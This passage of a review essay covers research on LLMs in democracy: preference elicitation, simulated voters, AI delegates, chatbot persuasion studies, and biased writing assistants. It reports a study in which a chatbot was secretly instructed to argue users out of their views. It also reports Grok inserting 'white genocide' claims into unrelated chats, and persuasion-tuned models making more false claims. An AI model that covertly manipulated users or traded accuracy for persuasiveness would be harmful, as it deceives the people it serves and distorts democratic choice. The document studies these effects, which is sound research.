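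Fulay and colleagues showed participants where the system had placed them and gave them a button to disagree with the prediction. Letting people correct a prediction is much closer to asking them what they want than just storing the prediction is. But it works only if people look at the prediction, and someone who doesn't press the button may agree or may not care enough to object.

### A short list that represents everyone

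A council cannot read a thousand transcripts, and a single summary could easily lose minority views. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to condense free-text opinions into a few statements that together represent the whole group. The rules studied in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally choose among options fixed in advance, but in this method an LLM can write new ones.

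The LLM has two jobs. It predicts the rating that any person would give any statement, and it writes statements that a given number of people would rate highly. To represent *n* people with *k* statements, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Write the statement that *n*/*k* of the people would rate most highly, judging each candidate by the least enthusiastic of its *n*/*k* strongest supporters.
2. Add it to the list and set those supporters aside, since they now have a statement.
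3. Repeat with everyone who remains until the list has *k* statements.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement speaks for 20 people.

Fish and colleagues proved that the list satisfies "balanced justified representation". In plain words, suppose a group is large enough to deserve one of the *k* statements, and some possible statement would satisfy every member of the group to a certain level. The list must then satisfy at least one member to that level. In symbols, let *N* be the set of people, *u*ᵢ(α) the rating person *i* would give statement α, and ω(*i*) the statement on the list that speaks for person *i*. Each statement speaks for *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. The guarantee holds if there is a way to assign the statements so that no group *S* ⊆ *N*, statement α and rating θ meet all three of these conditions:

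- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
- *u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every *i* in *S*
- *u*ᵢ(ω(*i*)) < θ for every *i* in *S*

If the bus town wants five statements to represent 1,000 residents, a group of 200 deserves one. If 200 night workers would all rate some statement α about the last bus at least 5 out of 6, the list must give at least one of them a statement that worker would rate at least 5. The other 199 may all get statements they would rate below 5, so the guarantee is weaker than "proportional representation" sounds. It is demanding in another way, because α can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has thought of.

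The proof assumes that the LLM does both jobs perfectly, so Fish and colleagues tested how close it comes. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion policy and to rate how well each of five example statements captured their viewpoint, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's other answers. It was off by 0.93 points on average, and when two ratings differed it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Writing the statements was harder because the LLM was poor at working out which people could agree with one another, so the researchers gave that part to a clustering algorithm.

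They then showed the finished list to a new sample of 100 US residents and matched each of the five statements to 20 of them. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

In this last step, people said how well a statement described their views, so the finished list is supported by better evidence than the predictions used to produce it. But they were not asked whether they wanted the statement as policy. Their answers also could not show whether another list would have suited them better. The procedure had already excluded many possible statements because of ratings that an LLM predicted, and nobody had the chance to dispute those predictions.

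### Simulated citizens

Researchers can poll simulated citizens without any real person taking part. Doing this openly is very different from passing off bots as survey respondents. In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) built 1,000 simulated residents of Taylor County, Texas, to find out what the county might think of a proposed data centre.

The researchers began with census totals for 12 characteristics, including age, income and education. The census didn't show how often these characteristics occur together, so they used a standard statistical method to estimate combinations that fit the totals. They drew 1,000 profiles from these estimates, gave an LLM each profile along with facts about the county and the project, and had it answer 13 questions. Simulating 4,000 residents, including some from a second county, cost $36.

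The answers depended heavily on which LLM played the residents. With GPT-5, 20% expected the economic effects to be positive and 80% expected them to be mixed. With Qwen-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 91% expected positive effects. About 40% of the residents played by GPT-5 distrusted the government's oversight, compared with almost none of those played by Qwen-Max. Wu and colleagues planned to calibrate the answers against a small survey of real residents but did not have the money. They found that the simulated residents' main concerns covered similar topics to those in a national poll, but this comparison cannot show what share of Taylor County supports the project.

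Elections allow a much better test because researchers can compare each simulated voter with a real one. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, took profiles of more than 10,000 Americans from surveys covering the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The profiles included race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Two LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, predicted how each person had voted. For 2020, each model was right about 85% of the time, and their estimates of the overall Democratic share were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 percentage points.

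The errors were much larger for some groups. The table shows how far Claude's estimate of the Democratic share was above (+) or below (−) the share that voters reported, in percentage points:

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| At most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

Claude made the gap between men and women about three times as large as it really was, and Llama exaggerated it by a similar amount. For Native American voters in 2020, both models put the Democratic share almost 14 points too high, although the survey included only 89 of them. For Black voters, the error was at most one point.

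A model can be right about 85% of individuals and still misjudge how a group votes, because its mistakes may not cancel out. Suppose it is wrong about 15 men in 100. If it mistakes eight Democratic voters for Republicans and seven Republican voters for Democrats, its estimate of the Democratic share among men is one point too low. If it mistakes twelve Democratic voters for Republicans and three Republican voters for Democrats, the estimate is nine points too low.

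Much of the error came from stereotypes. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude only a voter's gender, it assigned everyone of that gender to the same candidate every time. Removing gender from the full profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42% without making it significantly less accurate about individuals. Removing race instead increased the error, and Claude's estimate for Black voters fell to 18.5 points below the real figure. Removing personal information therefore does not always make a simulation fairer.

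The obvious fixes did not reduce Claude's errors. Asking the same question five times and taking the majority answer repeated its mistakes, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. Telling it to avoid under-representing a voter's racial or ethnic community raised its error for Native American voters from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

Even these results may overstate how accurately models can simulate voters. Qi and colleagues left out people who did not vote or who chose a third party, yet one proposed use of simulation is to estimate what non-voters want. Both models' training data also extend past all three elections, an advantage they would not have with a new proposal. Most importantly, the researchers could find the errors only because thousands of real people had said how they voted. A council that used simulation to save the cost of a survey could not tell which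 groups the simulation had got wrong.

### From predictions to delegates

Some researchers want to use predictions of citizens' preferences to extend participation. In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen trains a software agent that can express preferences on many more decisions than the citizen has time for. A voter could support some policies from each of two candidates instead of choosing one candidate's whole programme.

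In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested part of this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had compared pairs of policies from a set of 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained LLMs on some of each person's choices and used them to predict the rest. Unlike in Taylor County, the LLMs were filling gaps in what real people had said. They predicted the missing choices more accurately than a rule that assumed people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. Adding the predictions to a random sample of answers also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

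Habermolt, a public website, lets AI delegates take part in discussions while their users are away. A delegate interviews its user and keeps notes in a "memory" that the user can edit. It uses these notes to write an opinion on a new topic and rank statements that might express a shared position, and it may propose a statement itself. A voting rule combines the rankings to choose a consensus statement, and the result changes as delegates join or users make corrections.

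In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found that opinions written from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 delegates began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that delegates with little information write what the LLM would say anyway.

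Users can correct anything a delegate does, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted on the site ever revised one. Delegates act when users are absent, so many users may never have read what a delegate said for them, and we can't assume the other 83 were satisfied. When Low and colleagues compared ways of producing a consensus statement, they also used other LLMs, not the users, to judge which statement represented each person best.

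### Should AI be part of the decision itself?

Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that LLMs should be kept out of formal democratic decisions, however accurate their predictions, because those decisions have purposes that prediction does not serve.

Lazar and Manuali first argue that a majority vote gives the losing side a reason to accept the result, since anyone can understand the procedure and check the count. If an LLM writes a "consensus" statement from everyone's opinions, the losers cannot inspect how it produced the statement, and another run might produce a different one. They also cannot be sure that nobody tampered with the process, which people would have a strong incentive to do if the stakes were high. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that democracies are short of proposals, and suspect that some popular AI-written statements are just vague enough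 to hide a disagreement.

They object that AI delegates would take over things citizens do for themselves. Voting is how citizens authorise others to use power on their behalf, and taking part in politics may be good in its own right. People also change their minds when they deal with opponents directly, but a delegate trained on last month's answers treats them as fixed. Suppose an LLM correctly predicts that the pensioner would vote for bus plan A. The council has learned how she would vote, but she has not authorised anything, and she has had no chance to abstain, bargain, or be won over by a hospital cleaner she meets at the bus stop.

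Lazar and Manuali think LLMs could help governments process large numbers of public comments, provided the summaries meet a higher standard, because today's can change meanings and miss rare but important points. They are more hopeful about AI that helps citizens find information and talk to one another outside official procedures. They also accept that elected politicians often represent people badly, and say an experiment with faithful AI delegates would be worth running.

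A good way to address the worry about opacity is to let AI write the options and have people choose among them under a published rule. Chooi and colleagues show how such a rule could also protect minorities. They point out that the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups, selects among its drafts with a voting rule that lets even a slight majority override everyone else. They recommend choosing only from the "proportional veto core", the statements that remain when every group can block a share of them proportional to its size.

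For example, 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. More generally, a group *T* of the *n* voters blocks statement *a* if all its members prefer every statement in some set *S* to *a*, and

μ(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε,

where μ(*S*) is the share of the alternatives that belong to *S*, and ε is a small margin of error. The 200 night workers in the bus town, who make up 20% of residents, could veto a statement only if they all ranked it below more than 80% of the others. Small groups can therefore stop only what they dislike most. Unlike the bridging score, the rule protects any set of people with enough in common, whether or not an algorithm has put them in the same group.

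If real people do the ranking, those on the losing side can check the result, which answers much but not all of Lazar and Manuali's complaint about opacity. The share of alternatives that a group prefers depends on which alternatives the LLM tends to write, so a biased LLM could still make some vetoes easier than others. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters would need to find the source of the alternatives broadly acceptable. They tested their method on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, so it still needs a trial with people who have a stake in the outcome.

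Fulay and colleagues had 181 Americans vote on the three workplace policies and then told all of them that the decision had gone against them. Some participants first explored a map of other people's predicted positions and could listen to clips from those people's interviews. Among participants who had not been interviewed themselves, the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers are spread), a large effect. Among those who had been interviewed, the same estimates imply an increase of only about 0.18. The interview made people feel more heard, but they may have taken the loss harder because they had invested more in the process.

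This is weaker support for using AI in decisions than it first appears. The researchers fixed the outcomes beforehand and chose which profiles to display so that the average on the map matched the result. Participants came to trust a decision their votes could not have changed. The experiment shows that hearing from other people can help losers accept a result, but Lazar and Manuali ask whether losers have good reason to.

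"AI Persuasion and the Elicitation of Citizens' Preferences" also overstates one piece of evidence for its argument. It counts the 16% of people in the abortion study who chose neither of the top two ratings as seeing a significant gap between the statements and their views. But 15 of those 16 people said that their statement captured their view "well" or "very well".

The objection about participation is harder to answer. Defenders of delegates can say that most citizens take no part in most decisions now, so a delegate might express views that would otherwise go unheard. This is a fair point if officials treat the delegate's opinion as advice and the citizen can still vote. It is much less convincing if the delegate casts the vote, because the citizen would then have to notice and correct any mistake in time, which very few Habermolt users have done.

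## How strongly does AI persuade citizens?

Persuasion is in one way easier to measure than elicitation, because researchers do not need to know what anyone really thinks. They randomly assign some people to talk with a persuasive chatbot and others to do something else, ask everyone the same question afterwards, and compare the averages. A person's answer may still depend on what happens to come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman found, but this affects both groups and mostly averages out.

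Many of these experiments ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten points or that one person in five moved by 50, so it can't be read as 10% of people changing sides. Other experiments report the share of people who support a policy, or effects in standard deviations, so results from different studies often can't be compared directly.

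### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers told each LLM to persuade participants of a particular position. Conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. On average across versions of the experiment, participants' opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the LLM's position than those of a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation.

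A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, 36% to 42% of their effect remained.

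The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the LLMs:

| Change | Extra effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Send the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, with commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Tell the LLM to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Use ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
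| Personalise the arguments | 0.4 | 8.5 |

For a 2025 preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each draft reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the LLM drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. They report that this raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many small open models can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot without the safeguards that large companies put into theirs.

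Companies may also make their models more persuasive without intending to. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. Outsiders cannot tell which change in OpenAI's training was responsible.

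Personalisation mattered much less than many people feared after 2016, when Cambridge Analytica became famous for claiming it could target voters individually. Hackenburg and colleagues told the LLM what each person thought and why, and also trained models on details such as age, gender and party. On average, this added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no version added more than one point. Personalisation helps only if different people respond to different arguments, so the small gain suggests that an argument that works on one person usually works on others too. But an LLM that knows nothing about a person in advance can still adapt to her by answering her objections, so the 0.43 points measure only what the advance information adds.

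### More claims, less accuracy

Telling the LLM to use facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy in the *Science* study. Two strategies that draw on psychology did worse than telling the LLM to be as persuasive as it could. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and the other was deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. Both may still work well for human persuaders, since people might not believe that an LLM has experiences to exchange.

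Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when prompted to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

Many of the additional claims were wrong. An automated check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims in the study as accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told the model to use facts. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive replies also made open models slightly less accurate.

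The researchers estimated that a campaign combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation. A person would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones, instead of five and one.

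It is less clear whether the false claims help persuade people. When the researchers told one LLM to invent information, it became no more persuasive. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims. It was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Telling a model to use information does not always make it more persuasive, even though this instruction worked best on average in the *Science* study. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same instruction on newer LLMs in two experiments with 19,145 people. It made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive but the GPT models less persuasive. GPT-4.1, for example, moved about 17% of people to its side when simply told to persuade, and about 13% when told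 to use information.

Researchers disagree about whether persuasion by facts is good. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a pessimistic future in which each side looks for facts that suit it, invents them if it finds none, and tries to get them into the LLMs. He thinks this already happens without AI, and that facts will keep some of their value. In the bus town example, a chatbot that gives the pensioner the correct fare tables helps her choose the plan that serves her values. If it instead gives her 16 true claims and 7 false ones, it might help or mislead her, depending on which claims concern the fares.

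### Candidates in national elections

People usually know much more about presidential candidates than about the average policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions of presidential candidates. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an LLM that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Lin and colleagues told the LLM to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt to each person's stated political preferences.

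The conversations increased support for the candidate by two or three points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. Similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland had larger effects. About one voter in ten there came to support the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025, *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*). Argyle points out that the chatbots moved only people who initially opposed the candidate.

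In Massachusetts, the researchers also tried to change opinions on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effect exceeded ten points. This fits Zaller and Feldman's theory that people average the considerations that come to mind. A few new claims about psychedelic drugs can change the average a great deal for someone who has hardly thought about them, but the same number of claims about Trump would change it little, because most Americans had already heard hundreds.

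Facts again seem to explain much of the persuasive effect. In one trial, Lin and colleagues told the chatbot not to use facts or evidence, and it became about half as persuasive. Most of the claims were accurate, but chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. This was true in all three countries and with different LLMs, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to be truthful.

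The AI persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to (Nature Asia, 2025). Telling voters that they are talking with a partisan chatbot may be a good idea for other reasons, but these results suggest it would do little to protect them from being persuaded.

Myers and Rosenbluth report that a conversation was about four times as persuasive as a television advertisement from recent presidential elections, but their figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with different people. Chen and colleagues directly compared conversations with an LLM to a video of 30 to 60 seconds, using the question of whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Support for the lower fees rose by 13.5 percentage points among Americans who saw a video in favour of them, and by 20.3 points among those who talked with an LLM. But the typical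 conversation included more than 600 words from the LLM, far more than fits into a one-minute video, so the LLM may not have been more persuasive per minute of a voter's attention.

### Debaters and canvassers

Argyle reviewed the evidence from 2025 and described AI as a "very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader". None of those experiments had compared AI with especially persuasive people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which used 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people in the UK. The human persuaders included ordinary people and debaters, some of whom had been world champions. They competed for prizes, which went up to £1,000 for every group except the ordinary people.

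| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

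The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After using it, they made about 50% more claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance. Of people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

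Speed and quantity explain much of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The people it talked with also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell much further than their ratings of how well it had understood them.

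The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. But the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, and they limited the AI's speed and length together, so it is hard to say which of these mattered most. The debaters also don't quite fit the theory that making more claims is more persuasive. Their gain from coaching implies that they made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slower AI was with 12, perhaps because they chose better claims.

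People were very bad at noticing false claims. They were barely more likely to think a persuader had "lied or made things up" when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. So a campaign that cared only about winning would have little reason to check its chatbot's facts, unless someone else checked them.

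AI can also change what people do, including whether they sign petitions. In this study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. The software stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, and a real campaigner could do both. People may also respond differently to someone they know, or to a canvasser at their door.

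The most important qualification is that these effects mostly faded. A follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, reached 2,782 of the participants. Among them, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead over humans was down to 1.5 points. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

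### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers set up the persuasive conversation. In ordinary life, somebody has to start it, and the company that runs a chatbot could try to do so. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. These insertions were easy to notice, but a company could be more subtle.

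Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working chatbot to find out how well this would succeed. They recruited registered voters, mostly in California and Florida, who used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks:

- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do so only when the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.
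- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without these instructions.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, and then had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their views on UBI.

The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If opinions are treated as votes on a UBI of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot shifted the vote by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points. Even at the top of its margin of error, the covert effect was only 0.069 standard deviations.

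One reason for the difference is that 40% of the covert group never discussed UBI, and so never received any covert persuasion. After five weeks, the topic had come up for only a third of the group. The researchers then gave every group a daily economics story and suggested economic topics to discuss, which raised the figure to 60% by the end.

The figure of 0.034 is an average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including those it never reached. This average is the right one for judging what a company would achieve by changing its chatbot's instructions. To estimate the effect on people who actually received the persuasion, Velez and colleagues divided the average by the share of people whom the instructions had reached:

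effect on those reached = effect of assignment ÷ share reached because of the assignment

The researchers counted someone as reached only if the chatbot had argued its assigned side at least once. The secret instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, so the effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.068 standard deviations after allowing for rounding. This assumes that the instructions had no effect on anyone for whom the chatbot never argued its side, which seems reasonable. The researchers can't just compare people who discussed UBI with those who didn't, because people who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may differ in other ways.

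Exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold difference. A factor of about five remains because even the people the covert messages reached changed their views far less than the overt group. The covert messages contained a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Receiving more covert messages did not seem to increase persuasion. People whose earlier habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many conversations containing persuasive messages as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

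Timing probably accounts for some of the difference too. Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. Among people who had discussed a subject that let the chatbot bring up UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. The researchers warn against treating this as cause and effect, because the people who discussed such subjects that day were not a random group. Still, the estimate suggests that the tenfold figure overstates how much weaker covert persuasion is at the moment it happens.

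People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would presumably persuade more people, but more people would also notice. Outside auditors could detect the change by asking the chatbot the same questions every week.

The study covers one issue over eight weeks, and parts of its design made persuasion easier than usual. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. They paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. On abortion or immigration, a chatbot would have had fewer chances to raise the issue and probably met more resistance.

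In other ways the study may understate what a determined company could do. The researchers gave their chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. They did not try slanting its answers on many subjects at once, or changing which sources it relied on. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so they could not measure how long either effect lasted.

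### What this means for elections

Persuasive conversations can change the result of an election only if enough voters have them and the effect lasts until the vote. Suppose the company behind plan B in the bus town gets all 600 supporters of plan A to talk with its chatbot the day before the vote. If the conversations work as well as the overt ones about UBI, about 126 people switch and plan B wins by 526 to 474. If only 60 of the 600 agree to talk, about 13 switch and plan A wins by 587 to 413. If all 600 talk a month before the vote and 40% of the effect remains, about 50 switch and plan A still wins, by 550 to 450. Supporters of plan A could also run their own chatbot.

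Real voters seem to have few such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes Claude, of conversations in the United States in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 1 in 200 concerned elections or voting, and about 1 in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. But campaigns can raise the subject themselves, and some now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told Myers and Rosenbluth that it would be "very hard" to get people to engage with such chatbots.

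In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future because political views are hard to shift, persuasive messages must compete for attention, and people discount information from sources they distrust. He also points out that the *Science* study paid its participants to talk with LLMs.

The field experiment strongly supports Simon's claim about attention, but his claim that political views are hard to shift needs more qualification. Lin and colleagues changed some voters' opinions of Trump and Harris with three rounds of messages, even though participants knew what the chatbot was trying to do. It would be more accurate to say that voters are hard to reach and that their political views are hard to shift for long.

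Simon worries more that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and news organisations will erode trust in them, even if AI changes few votes. These experiments were not designed to test for this. The closest evidence is from Velez, whose covert group became less keen to use the chatbot again but trusted it about as much as other users did.

Others are more alarmed. Olejnik (*Weaponising AI*, 2026) argues that campaigns can now shape attitudes simply by producing large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding information. Chen and colleagues worry that someone could gain control of AI systems that people rely on for political advice. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if every campaign had the same AI, the companies that build it could influence the outcome by deciding which positions it will argue for.

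Much of this disagreement is about how people will use chatbots in future, which experiments on today's users can't settle. In a very close election, an effect as small as one percentage point could decide the result. If voters start to discuss politics with chatbots every week, it will also matter less that each conversation's effect fades, because another will soon follow. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Velez's weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect over eight weeks, but a few sentences about UBI every so often are a poor guide to the effect of regular, full-length political conversations.

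## Can asking people what they want change what they want?

The chatbots in those experiments had instructions to change people's minds. A council that only wants to know what residents think is more likely to offer them a writing assistant or an AI mediator to help them say it. These tools can also change people's views, and even when they don't, they can change what people appear to think.

### Biased autocomplete

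Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

Most of the same team then tested the idea on policy questions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, described in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words, all favouring testing, which they could accept by pressing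 Tab. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

On a five-point scale, people who wrote with autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. This difference is about an eighth of the scale's length, roughly the effect of openly persuasive chatbots on other issues. The list of arguments had a smaller effect, so the information in the suggestions cannot explain the whole shift.

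Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested text shifted. People who turned down every suggestion in favour of testing were probably more opposed to it than average, so comparing them with the unaided group should, if anything, have made a shift harder to detect. The second experiment avoided this problem by asking 1,097 people for their views weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the biased assistant moved from their earlier answers towards the view it promoted, while those who wrote unaided did not.

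About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most people denied that the assistant had influenced them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, as warnings have helped against misinformation. They told some people about the bias before the writing task and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in people's views.

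Warnings may work better in conversation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers told some people that an AI's training data might tilt its answers to the left or right, and the AI then persuaded them less. The difference may arise because people can discount a chatbot's argument as somebody else's, while a suggestion they have accepted is part of their own argument.

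The autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects and used deliberately biased assistants. An ordinary assistant would presumably push less consistently in one direction.

### From "What do I think?" to "Do I agree?"

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) studied how suggestions get into people's arguments. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session so the writers could say what they had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

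Suggestions appeared when a writer paused for about two seconds, often while working out what to say next, and the writer stopped thinking to read them. Many writers accepted suggestions that they broadly agreed with or that did not contradict what they had planned to say, even when they would never have made the point themselves. They then reworded the suggestion or added an example from their own lives. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others argued against suggestions they disliked, so even a rejected suggestion could determine what they wrote about.

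The writers generally felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. They could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times when Bhat and colleagues counted only words that people had typed themselves. If 20% of writers would have raised a topic anyway, about 50% and 29% would raise it after seeing a suggestion. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued what the writer had begun, so someone already writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. But people with a positive assistant wrote about noticeably different topics from people with a critical one, and the writers' own interests can't easily explain that difference.

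Suggestions on the screen change the question a resident is answering, which is a problem for anyone trying to elicit her views. With a blank page, she has to work out what she thinks about the buses, but with suggestions she mostly has to decide whether she agrees with each sentence that someone else's software picks. People on Polis also react to statements, but participants on any side can add their own.

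### Sounding more certain

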